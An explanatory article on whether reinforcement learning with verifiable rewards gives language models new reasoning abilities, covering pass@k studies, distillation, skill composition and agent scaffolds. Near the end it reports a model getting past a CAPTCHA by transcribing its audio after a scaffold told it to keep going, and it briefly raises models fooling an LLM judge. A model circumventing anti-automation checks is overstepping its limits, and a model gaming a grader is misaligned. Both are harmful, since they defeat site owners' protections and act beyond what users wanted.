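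For mathematics, the starting models were Meta's LLaMA-3.1-8B and several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 base models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters. The six benchmarks ranged from GSM8K, a set of school problems, to AIME 2024, a hard American competition with 30 problems. Each model got 128 attempts per problem on the easier benchmarks and 1,024 on the harder ones. For programming and problems with pictures, the starting models had already had some post-training, because RLVR works poorly on pure base models in those areas.

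The trained models were clearly ahead when each model had one attempt per problem. The base models improved faster with more attempts, caught up after tens or hundreds, and then overtook the trained models. On Minerva, a set of university-level science and mathematics questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more problems than its trained version at 128 attempts. Oat-Zero and DAPO, two trained models known for strong AIME results, started with leads of nearly 30% but also lost them. The base models did this with no solved examples in the prompt, even though they often wrote badly formatted or nonsensical replies without such examples.

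Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves on 2,000 olympiad-level problems, which let them observe how the model changed during training. They tested it on those problems and on 821 new ones of the same kind.

| Training steps | Training problems, 1 attempt | Training problems, 256 attempts | New problems, 1 attempt | New problems, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
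| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Most of the benefit on new problems came in the first 150 steps, with almost no loss at 256 attempts. The next 300 steps raised the single-attempt score by about 3 points but lowered the score at 256 attempts by more than 4. Six different training algorithms gave similar results. A trained model's output is also less varied, so the researchers sampled from it more randomly, until its output was as varied as the base model's. This helped a little, but the base model still scored higher when both models were given many attempts.

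### Solutions already within reach

Yue and colleagues argue from these results that every line of reasoning the trained model uses was already available in the base model, and that RLVR therefore makes existing solutions more likely without adding new ones.

Their lists of solved problems support this well. On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, and its trained version solved 19, all among those 23. On a stretch of about 50 programming problems, the trained model solved 20, and the starting model solved 19 of those. Lucky guesses could in principle explain the base model's successes in mathematics, so the researchers checked by hand its solutions to the 25 hardest GSM8K problems it ever got right. They found at least one sound solution for 24 of them.

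They also measured the perplexity of the trained model's solutions under the base model, which is lower when the base model assigns their tokens higher probability. It was as low as that of the base model's own more typical solutions. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because it covers only two problems and an average over a long solution can hide one decisive step. If a solution has 1,000 tokens and the base model would produce one crucial token only once in a million times, that token raises the perplexity of the whole solution by about 1.4%. The solution's perplexity would still look ordinary, even though the base model would almost never write that solution.

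A larger test mostly supports this conclusion, although reinforcement learning did let a model solve a few questions that its starting model did not. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash*, gave models between 1,024 and 16,384 attempts per question on most benchmarks. One of the trained models came from ProRL, a project that ran reinforcement learning for unusually long. Out of 3,404 questions, that model and its starting model both solved 2,388. The trained model alone solved 48, and the starting model alone solved 175.

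In some cases the training only made success reliable. On a set of hard graph-colouring puzzles, the starting model solved 12% on one attempt and an earlier ProRL model solved 96%, but both reached 100% with 2,048 attempts. On three other kinds of puzzle, the ProRL model kept its lead up to the largest number of attempts tried. The 48 new questions were also mostly on subjects other than mathematics, which the starting model had probably practised less. The starting model had learned from DeepSeek R1's solutions, so the comparison doesn't show what its original base model could do.

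### Learning from another model's solutions

Distillation had a different effect from RLVR. Yue and colleagues compared the base model Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a version trained by RLVR and a version distilled from DeepSeek R1. The distilled model solved a much larger share of the problems than the base model at every number of attempts they tried.

RLVR can reinforce only what the model itself has written, whereas distillation trains the student on a teacher's solutions. This raises the probability of each token in those solutions, including steps that the student would hardly ever have written. A problem that the student always fails gives GRPO no training signal, but distillation can still use it if the teacher has solved it.

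Teachers and training data differ between published models, so Wu and colleagues ran a closer comparison. They trained the same base model on the same collection of problems in two ways, by fine-tuning on supplied solutions and by reinforcement learning. With 256 attempts per question, fine-tuning kept or increased the number of solved questions on all six benchmarks, while reinforcement learning reduced it on four. The figures for Minerva show the trade-off:

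| Model | Solved with 1 attempt | Solved with 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | – | 63.2% |
| Fine-tuned on solutions | 36.0% | 66.9% |
| Reinforcement learning | 40.8% | 55.2% |

So which method looks better depends on whether the user can afford many attempts and has a way to check them.

The comparison shows that a student can gain new abilities in post-training, but distillation cannot be their original source, because the teacher had to acquire them first. The teacher, DeepSeek R1, learned partly through reinforcement learning. If its solutions contain reasoning that a smaller base model would practically never produce, that reasoning may have come from better pretraining, from reinforcement learning, or from both.

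### Right answers from wrong reasoning

Answers to AIME problems are whole numbers from 0 to 999. A program that guessed at random would get the right answer at least once in 1,024 tries about 64% of the time. A base model's guesses are better than random, so luck could account for much of a high pass@k on these problems.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, therefore counted an attempt as correct only if both its reasoning and its answer were right. They call this measure CoT-Pass@K, where CoT stands for "chain of thought". Another language model checked each solution three times, and the researchers inspected doubtful cases by hand. In one such case, a problem about a rhombus, the base model wrongly assumed the shape was a square but still reached the right answer.

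They compared the base model Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, which other researchers had trained from it on 17,000 mathematics problems. On ordinary pass@k, the base model caught up, as in the earlier study. On CoT-Pass@K, the trained model stayed clearly ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 up to 1,024 attempts. The gap was larger on the 2025 problems, which the base model could not have memorised because they appeared after its training data ended.

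The advantage did not extend to every benchmark. On two easier sets, MATH-500 and AMC23, the base model could also find properly reasoned solutions with enough attempts. On Minerva, the training did not improve results, perhaps because many of that benchmark's questions are about physics, while the training problems were all mathematics with whole-number answers.

Wen and colleagues also explain how a reward for answers alone can improve reasoning. Let α be the chance that correct reasoning ends in the right answer, β the chance that faulty reasoning does (a different β from the one above), and c the share of attempts with correct reasoning. In a large group, the average advantages are

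correct reasoning: (1 − c)(α − β) / σ

faulty reasoning: −c(α − β) / σ

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If α is 0.9, β is 0.1 and c is 0.2, correct reasoning gets an average advantage of about 1.46 and faulty reasoning about −0.36. As long as good reasoning leads to right answers more often than bad reasoning does, training favours it. The proof assumes a group that contains both successes and failures. It therefore explains how sound reasoning becomes more common, but not how a model could find it for the first time.

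The experiment's weak point is its judge, an 8-billion-parameter model. A trained model might learn to write solutions whose errors such a judge would miss. The hand checks make this unlikely to explain the whole gap, but the two research groups' hand checks are hard to reconcile. Yue and colleagues could clearly judge six of the AIME 2024 problems that their smaller base model rarely solved, and they found sound reasoning for five. Guessing seems to inflate the base models' scores but not to account for most of their successes.

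Programs are much harder to get right by luck, because they have to pass a set of tests. Wen and colleagues used ordinary pass@k and found that AceReason-Nemotron-7B beat the distilled model it started from on most versions of LiveCodeBench, a set of competition programming problems, at up to 1,024 attempts. A second trained model's lead came entirely from medium and hard problems. Wu and colleagues also tested a 7-billion-parameter AceReason model, but on a broader set of non-mathematical tasks that included LiveCodeBench, where it gained 23 questions and lost 47. RLVR can apparently expand the range of problems a model can solve in the area it practises while reducing it elsewhere.

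### Too much practice on solved problems

A fall in pass@256 shows that a model lost more problems than it gained, but the model may still have gained some. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (June 2026), Yuan, Chen and colleagues argue that the losses in standard training have an avoidable cause.

Suppose a model solves a problem in one of eight training attempts. If that is its true success rate, its chance of failing 256 times in a row is about 1.4 in 10^15. More practice on that problem can make the model more reliable, but it cannot noticeably improve pass@256, the chance of at least one success in 256 attempts. It can still do harm by concentrating the model's output on the solutions it already produces most often. In one run with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the share of training problems that the model solved in at least seven of eight attempts rose from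 16% to 64%, so most of the later training went into problems that the model could already solve. Between the fifth and the twentieth pass through the data, the average score on two harder benchmarks rose from 37.3% to 37.7% with one attempt per problem, but fell from 75.2% to 70.6% with 256.

The researchers then repeated the training but updated the model only on problems where all eight attempts had failed. Pass@256 rose above the base model's on both benchmarks. Updating only on problems with more successes tended to lower pass@256.

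The rule that a group of failures gives no signal doesn't apply here, because this version of the training gives −1 for a wrong attempt and does not subtract the group's average. When all eight attempts fail, it makes all eight less likely. Since there is no correct attempt to reinforce, this probably widens the model's search more than it teaches any particular method.

The base model may already have been able to solve some problems in the failing group. Yuan and colleagues calculate that if a model has a 99% chance of solving a problem at least once in 256 attempts, it will still fail all eight training attempts about 87% of the time. Some of the gain may therefore have come from reinforcing rare solutions that the base model could already produce.

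Their full method puts most of the weight on problems the model fails, some on problems with one to three successes, and none on the rest. The table gives the share of problems solved with 256 attempts.

| Benchmark | Base model | Ordinary reinforcement learning | Weighted towards failing problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 96.2% | 92.0% | 96.6% |
| OlympiadBench | 78.5% | 68.7% | 78.5% |
| Minerva | 80.9% | 72.4% | 81.1% |
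| AIME 2025 | 53.3% | 50.0% | 63.3% |

The method clearly prevents the losses. The evidence that it adds anything is weaker, because the only large gain is on AIME 2025, where ten points is three of the 30 problems. The trained model still did much better than the base model on a single attempt, for instance scoring 37.1% on Minerva, up from 24.4%, so a model can become more reliable without losing variety.

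The study also tracked individual problems through ordinary training. The base model had failed all 256 attempts at each of 265 problems from three benchmarks. Early in training, the model solved 70 of these at least once. By the end it could solve 38 of them, but it could no longer solve 152 other problems that the base model could.

Many of these changes could be luck. If a problem's success rate has not changed, and the two models together solve it once in 512 attempts, that success is equally likely to come from either model. If they solve it five times, the probability that all five successes come from the later model by chance is about 3%. Only three of the 38 gains were based on five or more successes, compared with 32 of the 152 losses. Ordinary RLVR may well have enabled the model to solve a few new problems, but these results are much better evidence that it made the model unable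 to solve some that it could solve before.

### A little help from a teacher

In another study from June, *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) address the all-failed groups by giving the model solutions to imitate. They first gave each model 256 attempts at every training problem to find the limit of its ability. They then picked ten problems that the model typically first solved after just over 32 attempts, and ten that were slightly too hard for it to solve in 256. They fine-tuned the model on a teacher's solutions to these 20 problems and ran ordinary GRPO on problems of suitable difficulty. They repeated the cycle three times, looking for the model's new limit each time.

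They tried this on five models of 7 or 8 billion parameters and tested them on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH500. Pass@256 rose by 9.8 percentage points on average, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5. Across the five models, the starting versions left 538 test problems unsolved after 256 attempts. The curriculum versions solved 226 of these but left 350 problems unsolved, so they must also have failed on 38 that the starting versions had solved.

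The averages don't show how much results vary between models. Ordinary RLVR raised Qwen3-8B's pass@256 by about 14 points but lowered LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct's by about 15, so it does not always narrow the range of problems a model can solve.

Some of the starting scores also look too low to reflect the models' mathematical ability. DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, which Wen and colleagues used to check AIME solutions, solved only 15.2% of MATH500 problems on one attempt here. A limit on answer length or a formatting problem seems a likely cause. If so, part of the improvement could come from learning to finish an answer in the expected form.

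Even if the gains in mathematics are real, the curriculum is partly distillation. The teacher's solutions covered only about 60 problems per model, far fewer than in a normal distillation run, but these were exactly the problems on which the model had learned little or nothing from its own attempts. Cai and colleagues intend the teacher to introduce new patterns of reasoning and the reinforcement learning to make them stable. The combination works better than ordinary RLVR, but this comparison cannot show how much reinforcement learning would have added without the teacher.

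### One success in a million

All these studies test whether a solution was "in the base model", but that phrase has no clear meaning unless the number of attempts is specified. A language model gives every possible token a probability above zero, so it also gives every finite text a probability above zero, as Wu and colleagues point out. In that sense, the base model contains every correct proof and working program, along with every wrong one. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even picking tokens at random would produce the right solution given an astronomical number of attempts, and they base their argument on numbers of attempts that are feasible in practice.

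The table shows the chance of at least one success for various success rates. A typical training group has eight attempts, and Yue and colleagues' main comparisons allow at most 1,024.

| Success rate per attempt | 8 attempts | 1,024 attempts | 1 million attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 57% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 1 in 100 | 7.7% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.8% | 64% | almost 100% |
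| 1 in 1 million | 0.0008% | 0.1% | 63% |
| 1 in 1 billion | almost 0% | 0.0001% | 0.1% |

Suppose a base model solves a problem once in a million attempts, and training raises this to 30%. With 1,024 attempts, the base model would fail about 99.9% of the time, while the trained model would almost certainly succeed. This would count as a new ability by the standards of Wen and colleagues and of the overtraining and curriculum studies. Yue and colleagues would have to agree, by the rule they applied in their experiments. But someone who holds that RLVR only brings out what is already there could ask for ten million attempts. The base model would then almost certainly succeed too, and training would be judged to have only improved reliability, although neither model had changed.

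For most purposes the first verdict is more useful. If each attempt takes 1,000 tokens, a million attempts take a billion tokens, and somebody still has to find the one that worked. Worse, no result could count against the second verdict. Yue and colleagues tested a better claim, because it could have been false. They tested whether the base model can find the trained model's solutions within about a thousand attempts, and for the models and problems they studied, it mostly could.

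The example also shows why saying that RLVR only makes existing solutions more likely can be misleading. In Zhou's formula, going from one in a million to 30% requires a β of about 13, which is possible in theory. But a model that practises on this problem in groups of eight would need about 125,000 groups, on average, to see its first success. Until then, GRPO would give it no signal from the problem. An improvement this large would almost certainly have to come from practice on other problems.

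Practice on other tasks can enable a model to solve a hard problem that it almost never solved before, if the problem consists of many easier decisions. A task with 20 decisions, each of which the model gets right half the time, has a success rate of about one in a million. If practice raises each decision to 94%, the success rate rises to about 29%. Fixing a bug in a large project is plausibly like this, since the model has to choose the right file, read the right function, and interpret several test results. Training would then look like a gain in reliability to someone measuring single decisions, but like a new ability to someone measuring finished bug fixes.

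### How much training the experiments used

Most of these experiments used small models and little computation. Yuan and colleagues ran their training on four chips. Wen and colleagues repeated the DAPO training on 32 chips for just over two weeks to study how reasoning changes during training. Pretraining the largest Olmo 3 model took about 100 times as many chip-days, running for 47 days on up to 1,024 chips, and leading companies train much larger models.

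The first commercial reasoning models also had little reinforcement learning relative to their pretraining. It raised the total cost of training by only about 1%, according to *How well does RL scale*. Much of their improvement came from longer reasoning, with chains of thought about 30 times as long in one example. Pass@k counts attempts but ignores their length, so if a trained model writes 30 times as much per attempt, a fair comparison at equal computation would give the base model 30 attempts for each of the trained model's. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* cautions that there is little data on how the benefits of reinforcement learning grow with computation, and that developers have probably become more efficient at it since then.

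More training could either narrow or widen the range of problems a model can solve. In the experiments that tracked this, longer training mostly narrowed it further. When Wu and colleagues trained a distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model for 300 steps, the number of olympiad problems it had gained fell from 13 at step 30 to 5 at step 300, while the number it had lost rose from 22 to 61. But researchers in these experiments usually train the model repeatedly on one fixed set of problems. A company that keeps adding problems at the edge of what its model can do would have fewer all-failed groups and less needless practice, and each newly solved problem could bring slightly harder ones within reach.

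*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) reports that when total compute was small, it was best to use nearly all of it for pretraining, because reinforcement learning worked poorly on a weak starting model. The best share for reinforcement learning grew with total compute. Yet for the larger models, additional reinforcement learning kept raising pass@1 while pass@16 barely changed. This suggests that giving reinforcement learning more compute is worthwhile even when it mainly improves reliability.

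The question remains open for frontier models. OpenAI has not released the base model behind o3, so outside researchers cannot test whether it would solve the problems that o3 solves if given thousands of attempts.

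## How training combines simple skills into new ones

The last section described a task with 20 decisions, which a model almost never completed until each decision became more reliable. The example suggests a position between the two sides, that pretraining supplies the parts of an ability, such as reading an error message or editing a function, and reinforcement learning combines them into a new ability. Some supporters of this position argue that making the parts more reliable is enough, while others argue that the model also has to practise putting them together.

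### More combinations than text

The idea goes back to Arora and Goyal's *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (2023), which tries to explain pretraining. The paper describes a diagram with skills on one side and short pieces of text on the other, with lines joining each piece to the skills needed to understand it. One example is "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." Grammar allows "they" to mean either group, so the reader also has to know that demonstrations can turn violent. A model without that knowledge will tend to predict the surrounding text badly and so have a higher loss.

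Arora and Goyal assume that each piece of text draws on a random set of skills and that loss falls with scale in the usual way. They then prove that competence at combinations of several skills improves almost as fast as competence at single skills. With 10,000 skills, there are more than 400 trillion possible sets of four, about 75 times the number of tokens in Olmo 3's general pretraining text, so most of these sets cannot have appeared in the training data. A model that can handle even a tenth of them must have learned combinations that were missing from that data.

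The skills in real texts aren't combined at random, so the proof is better evidence that such learning is possible than of how much of it happens. The proof is also about understanding a short text, which is easier than carrying out a long procedure without a mistake.

### Eight steps

In a long procedure, small improvements to each step compound. Suppose a problem takes eight steps, and a model gets each step right 70% of the time. If the steps succeed or fail independently, the formula from the second section gives a success rate of 0.70^8, or about 6%. If training raises the reliability of each step to 95%, the success rate becomes 0.95^8, or about 66%. The model has learned no new steps and is about a third more reliable at each one, but it solves the whole problem more than 11 times as often.

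Whether this counts as a new ability depends on the length of the problem. The last column of the table shows how often the untrained model would succeed at least once in 128 attempts.

| Steps | Success at 70% per step | Success at 95% per step | At least one success in 128 attempts at 70% per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 95% | almost 100% |
| 4 | 24% | 81% | almost 100% |
| 8 | 5.8% | 66% | almost 100% |
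| 16 | 0.33% | 44% | 35% |
| 24 | 0.02% | 29% | 2.4% |

The untrained model can solve an eight-step problem if it has enough attempts, but it usually can't solve a 24-step one, although training made exactly the same difference to each step in both cases.

### Practising one operation at a time

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* tests this account directly. The paper counts a model as unable to solve a problem if all 128 attempts fail, and as able to solve it if at least 12.5% succeed. Results in between count as neither.

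The researchers invented four small algebra systems that could not have appeared in the models' pretraining data. In one, loosely based on the Enigma cipher machine, the model combines two groups of three letters by adding them position by position, counting A as 0 and starting again after Z. Combining A, C, Z with B, B, C gives B, D, B. The other systems involve coded moves along a line, knitting instructions that can cancel each other out, and a Rubik's Cube. The researchers used GRPO to train Qwen, Llama and Gemma models of 3 to 12 billion parameters only on single operations, with 12,800 examples. They then tested the models on 800 problems that chained two to five operations.

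Of the problems that the models had failed 128 times before training, 22.6% became solvable by the paper's definition, with an average success rate of 60%. Success on whole problems also correlated with the product of the success rates on the separate steps, as the compounding account predicts, with correlations between 0.69 and 0.96. However, training made Llama and Gemma noticeably worse at some operations that they had done well before.

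However, 128 failures are fairly weak evidence that a model lacks an ability. The paper gives the example of a problem with five steps, each with a 30% success rate, so the chance of solving the whole problem is 0.24%. At that rate, a model would fail all 128 attempts about 73% of the time, but with the 1,024 attempts that Yue and colleagues allowed on their hardest tests, it would succeed at least once about 92% of the time. The models also started with average rewards near zero even on single operations. Some of them may not have been giving their answers in the required form, and learning to do so would have raised their scores on both short and long problems.

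### Functions inside functions

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, found that practice on single steps was not enough. (They are not the Yuan and colleagues who studied overtraining.) They taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct 25 functions that change a string of letters. One removes repeated neighbours, turning "tiheass" into "tiheas", and another puts brackets around every letter. The functions had meaningless names such as func_16, so the model could not guess what they did. The researchers showed the model each function's code, collected its correct answers, and fine-tuned it on those answers with the code removed, so that it had to remember what each function did.

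The researchers then divided the functions into two sets, one for further training and the other for testing. The model had already learned every function in the test set but had not been trained to combine them. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train one copy of the model on single functions and another on pairs, such as func_2(func_16(x)), rewarding the second copy only when its final string was correct. They trained a third copy on pairs with supervised training, repeatedly fine-tuning it on its own correct attempts.

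| Functions in the problem | Predicted by compounding, at 90% per function | Reinforcement learning on single functions | Reinforcement learning on pairs | Supervised training on pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | about 90% | – | – |
| 2 | 81% | under 25% | 64% | 15% |
| 3 | 73% | near 0% | about 30% | at most 2.6% |
| 4 | 66% | near 0% | about 15% | – |

The copy that practised single functions did far worse on combinations than the compounding formula predicts. To find out why, the researchers had another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, sort the answers to problems with three functions. The formula assumes that a model attempts every step, but models without reinforcement learning on pairs ignored the combination altogether in more than half of their answers, for instance by working out only one function. In more than 35%, they misread how the functions fitted together. After reinforcement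 learning on pairs, the model never ignored the combination, and its most common mistake was to get a single function wrong.

The experiment may have caused part of this problem. The model had just learned from about 116,000 answers that each involved only one function, which could have taught it to stop after one. Part of the gain from reinforcement learning on pairs would then have come from undoing that tendency. That would not explain the whole gain, though, because the model also improved on problems with three and four functions, which it had never practised.

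On hard problems, the gap widened with more attempts. On problems with five functions, a copy trained on both single functions and pairs led the starting model by 4 percentage points with one attempt and by about 25 points with roughly a thousand. On problems with one or two functions, the lead shrank as the number of attempts grew, as Yue and colleagues had also found. Yuan and colleagues suspect that the earlier experiments used problems the base models could already solve with enough attempts, so reinforcement learning did little to encourage new abilities.

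Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, studied how such combinations form. They pretrained a model on simple rules for rewriting symbols, so they knew exactly what it had seen, and checked every step it wrote during reinforcement learning. The model first became more reliable at single rewrites, then began to merge several into one valid larger step, which it reused on other problems. After training on a similar test, simplifying logic circuits, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model could find compressed solutions within 16 attempts that it had rarely produced in 1,024 attempts before.

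### From strings to sums

If reinforcement learning had taught the string model only particular combinations of functions, that training should not help it on an unrelated task. Yuan and colleagues tested this with Countdown, a puzzle in which the player reaches a target by doing arithmetic on given numbers. For example, a player given 95, 14 and 18 can reach 99 with 95 + 18 − 14.

A model fine-tuned on the basic skills of both tasks solved about 17% of Countdown puzzles with three numbers. Reinforcement learning on single string functions raised this to about 20%. When that training also included pairs of functions, the figure rose to 35%, although the model had done no reinforcement learning on Countdown. With four numbers, this model solved about 6% of puzzles, while the others solved almost none. A model with the same reinforcement learning on pairs of string functions, but no training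 in Countdown's basic skills, failed completely.

So something about combining steps carried over, but only to a task whose parts the model already knew. It may have been a fairly general habit, such as keeping track of intermediate results and not stopping early. It is unlikely that just any reinforcement learning would have had the same effect, because the copy that practised single functions did not show it.

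### Reliable parts, failed combinations

The position would be hard to defend if models kept failing at combinations of skills even though they could do every part, or if reinforcement learning improved performance on tasks whose parts the base model couldn't do. Several groups have found combinations that models fail at.

In *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026), He, Li and colleagues trained models to update data structures such as lists and search trees. Some copies practised one operation at a time, such as inserting a 4 into a list, and others practised whole sequences of operations. Practice on sequences also helped with single operations, but practice on single operations helped much less with sequences. The difference was largest on a task that required working out several branches separately and then merging the results. Every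 copy was close to perfect on the single steps, but as the problems grew, the copy that had practised only those steps soon scored almost zero on the whole task.

The paper also gives a mathematical reason. Under its assumptions,

chance of failing the whole task ≤ C × average error on single steps

where C is at least the number of steps, and grows if the whole task often puts the model in situations that were rare in practice. With 20 steps and a 1% error rate, the bound is 20% at best. If one of those situations is ten times rarer in practice than in the whole task, C rises to 200, and the bound no longer rules anything out. In a task with branches, several different steps can be ready to do at the same time. The model never faces that situation when it practises one step at a time, so even perfect scores on single steps could not rule out failure on the whole task.

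How hard a combination of steps is to learn can depend on their arrangement as well as their number. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, found that models trained on Countdown learned balanced expressions, such as (a + b) × (c + d), before deep, lopsided ones. Expressions that nest to the right, such as a − (b × (c + d)), stayed fragile. Both examples have three operations, so a formula that only counts steps would rate them as equally hard.

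Other experiments cast doubt on whether reinforcement learning can create a combination of skills at all. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter model on arithmetic with disguised numbers, then used reinforcement learning to train it on chains of three to five problems in which each answer fed into the next. The reinforcement learning helped a great deal if the fine-tuning had included chains of two, but otherwise it brought no improvement, even though the model had the separate skills. They say this is in tension with Yuan and colleagues' result.

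Ma and Anand (2026), in *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training*, got a similar result with programs that transform coloured grids. When models had been fine-tuned only on one-step programs, reinforcement learning left their success rate on two-step programs at 0%. Fine-tuning on 250 two-step examples raised it to 33.6%, measured with 64 attempts per task. Two-step examples that could be reduced to a single step taught the models almost nothing about combining steps. For example, flipping a grid vertically and then horizontally is the same as rotating it by 180 degrees, which is a single operation.

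### The first successful combination

The results probably disagree because reinforcement learning needs an occasional success to reinforce. The string model already solved about 5% of problems with three functions before it practised pairs. At that rate, a group of 16 attempts would contain at least one success 56% of the time, and pairs are easier, so successes on them would be more frequent. Ma and Anand's models apparently had no successes on two-step programs to learn from.

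*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) measures how reliably a model does each part of a task before training, and how often it produces a complete solution. If the model can do both, reinforcement learning should make its solutions more reliable. If it knows the parts but almost never completes a solution, it may first need easier problems or some worked examples that combine the parts. If it lacks the parts, it needs to learn those first. In experiments with three small models, some that did every part reliably still failed to improve because they never produced a complete solution during training. After they were given a modest number of worked examples, reinforcement learning brought large gains.

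So a failed combination refutes only the simple version of the position, in which making the parts more reliable is always enough. A new combination may also be partly due to the supervised examples that produced the first successes.

Practice on combinations can also help outside artificial tasks. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined ordinary mathematics problems so that solving each one required the answer to the one before. On chains of three problems, a 4-billion-parameter model reached 69% accuracy after training on pairs, compared with 40% after training on the original problems. For a 30-billion-parameter model, the figures were 78% and 58%. Joined problems are harder as well as longer, so part of the gain may come from more demanding practice. In a small test by He and colleagues, a model that had practised calling a software tool once per request did poorly on requests that needed several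 calls.

### Missing parts

The evidence that reinforcement learning cannot easily teach a model simple skills it lacks is more consistent. Krishnamurthy and colleagues taught some models to solve problems only by working forwards from the start, and others only by working backwards from the result. On problems that suit working backwards, the forward-only models scored 10.7% before reinforcement learning and 11.0% after it. Models taught both methods improved from 47.0% to 95.7% across all the problems, mostly because they learned when to use each method.

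Cheng, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite*, found something similar with questions about invented people that required a model to combine memorised facts with facts in the prompt. Reinforcement learning on these questions generalised well only if the model had already learned both to recall facts and to read them from a prompt. Direct supervised training on the combined questions gave 90% accuracy on familiar kinds of question, but only 18% on questions involving a relationship, such as "advisor", that no training question had included.

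*OMEGA* (2025), a set of mathematics tests, and *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), which used programming tasks, both report that after reinforcement learning, models scored near zero on problems that needed a qualitatively new approach. Combining familiar skills mostly failed in the mathematics tests but worked in the programming ones. *RL Grokking Recipe* suggests that joining modules of code is easier than finding a new line of reasoning.

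None of these experiments found a clear gain on a task whose parts the base model lacked. If one did, a researcher could always dismiss the gain by dividing the task into smaller parts until the base model could already do all of them. At the extreme, every solution is a combination of tokens that the model can already write. Qu therefore proposes that researchers settle the list of parts and measure the model's ability on them before training begins. That is fairly easy for string functions but much harder for a task like fixing a bug in a large project, where two programmers might not agree on what the parts are.

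## What the scaffold contributes

Whether a system fixes a bug depends on both the model's training and the scaffold, which is the software the model works inside. Researchers can change the scaffold without changing the model's parameters, so training cannot explain any difference in the results. They have found differences ranging from almost nothing to more than 50 points out of 100, depending on the model and the scaffolds compared.

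### One cycle of an agent

Suppose a model has read a bug report and edited a function, and is about to run the project's tests. The table shows one cycle of its work.

| Step | What the software does | What the model decides |
|---|---|---|
| Building the context | Puts together the instructions, the list of tools, the bug report and earlier results, and shortens the history when it gets too long | Nothing directly, although its earlier choices affect which files are there |
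| Choosing a tool | Offers a fixed set of tools and rejects malformed calls | Which tool to call and with what arguments |
| Running the tool | Executes the command, within limits on permissions and time | Sometimes a time limit of its own |
| Returning the result | Captures the output and may cut or filter it | What the output means |
| Checking | May run tests, or ask the model to look over its work | Whether to write and run tests, and what they cover |
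| Retrying | May resume an interrupted answer or start a fresh attempt | Whether to correct the call, change the patch or try another approach |
| Stopping | Ends the run at a limit on time, turns or repeated errors | Whether to declare the task finished |

A benchmark score depends on everything in the middle column, but most leaderboards name only the model. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) complain about this in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*.

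When something goes wrong, the model usually starts the repair. *Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared runs by five models on Terminal-Bench 4, a set of hard command-line tasks. In 180 of the 192 cases where a model responded to a sign of failure, it did so without prompting from the software. In runs that passed, 81% of the responses were a diagnosis or a repair, against 56% in runs that failed. Recovering from errors therefore seems to be mostly a skill of the model, but the model can use it only if it learns that there was an error.

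In one pair of runs, Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, had to move a text box in an image. In both scaffolds, it started an image editor with a script that never closed the program, so the command could not finish. One scaffold, openJiuwen, stopped the command at its 300-second limit and returned a timeout message. The model then worked out what was missing from the script, found that the editor had already saved the image, checked it and passed. The other scaffold, PI, sets no time limit by default, so the command ran until the task's 40-minute deadline. The model never received another message, so its failure in PI doesn't show whether it could have recovered.

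OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra mostly avoids this problem because it sets its own time limit on more than half of its commands in PI. Either the model or the scaffold can provide this safeguard, so a model that already sets time limits loses little in a scaffold that doesn't.

Scaffolds can also stop a model too early. The OpenHands scaffold ends a run when the same action keeps failing. It did this 55 times in the study, and in 48 of those runs Kimi K3 kept sending an edit command without the text to insert. Only one of the 55 runs scored above zero. In openJiuwen, a scaffold with separate tools for writing and editing files, Kimi K3 did not make this mistake.

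A scaffold can also elicit an ability the model already has. On one shopping task, GPT-6 Astra met a test meant to keep out automated visitors. In three scaffolds, it stopped and asked the user to complete the test, and in two of them the run ended there. The third, openJiuwen, sent a standard message telling the model to continue with the original task, and sent it again when the model stopped a second time. The model then installed a speech recogniser, transcribed the audio version of the test and finished the task. The message contained no instructions for doing this, so the ability came from the model. The user probably would not have wanted it to get past the test.

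### Retries with a checker

Repeated attempts are the simplest way for a scaffold to get more out of an unchanged model. Suppose a model's patch works 30% of the time, and the software tests each patch and asks for another if it fails. By the pass@k formula, the chance that at least one of five patches works is

1 − 0.7^5 ≈ 83%

Two attempts give 51%, three give 66% and ten give 97%, although the model is no better at writing patches.

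The 83% figure holds only if every bug has the same 30% chance of being fixed on each attempt. If the model instead fixes half the bugs 60% of the time and never fixes the other half, it still averages 30% on one attempt, but five attempts raise this only to about 49%, because retrying does not help with the bugs it cannot fix.

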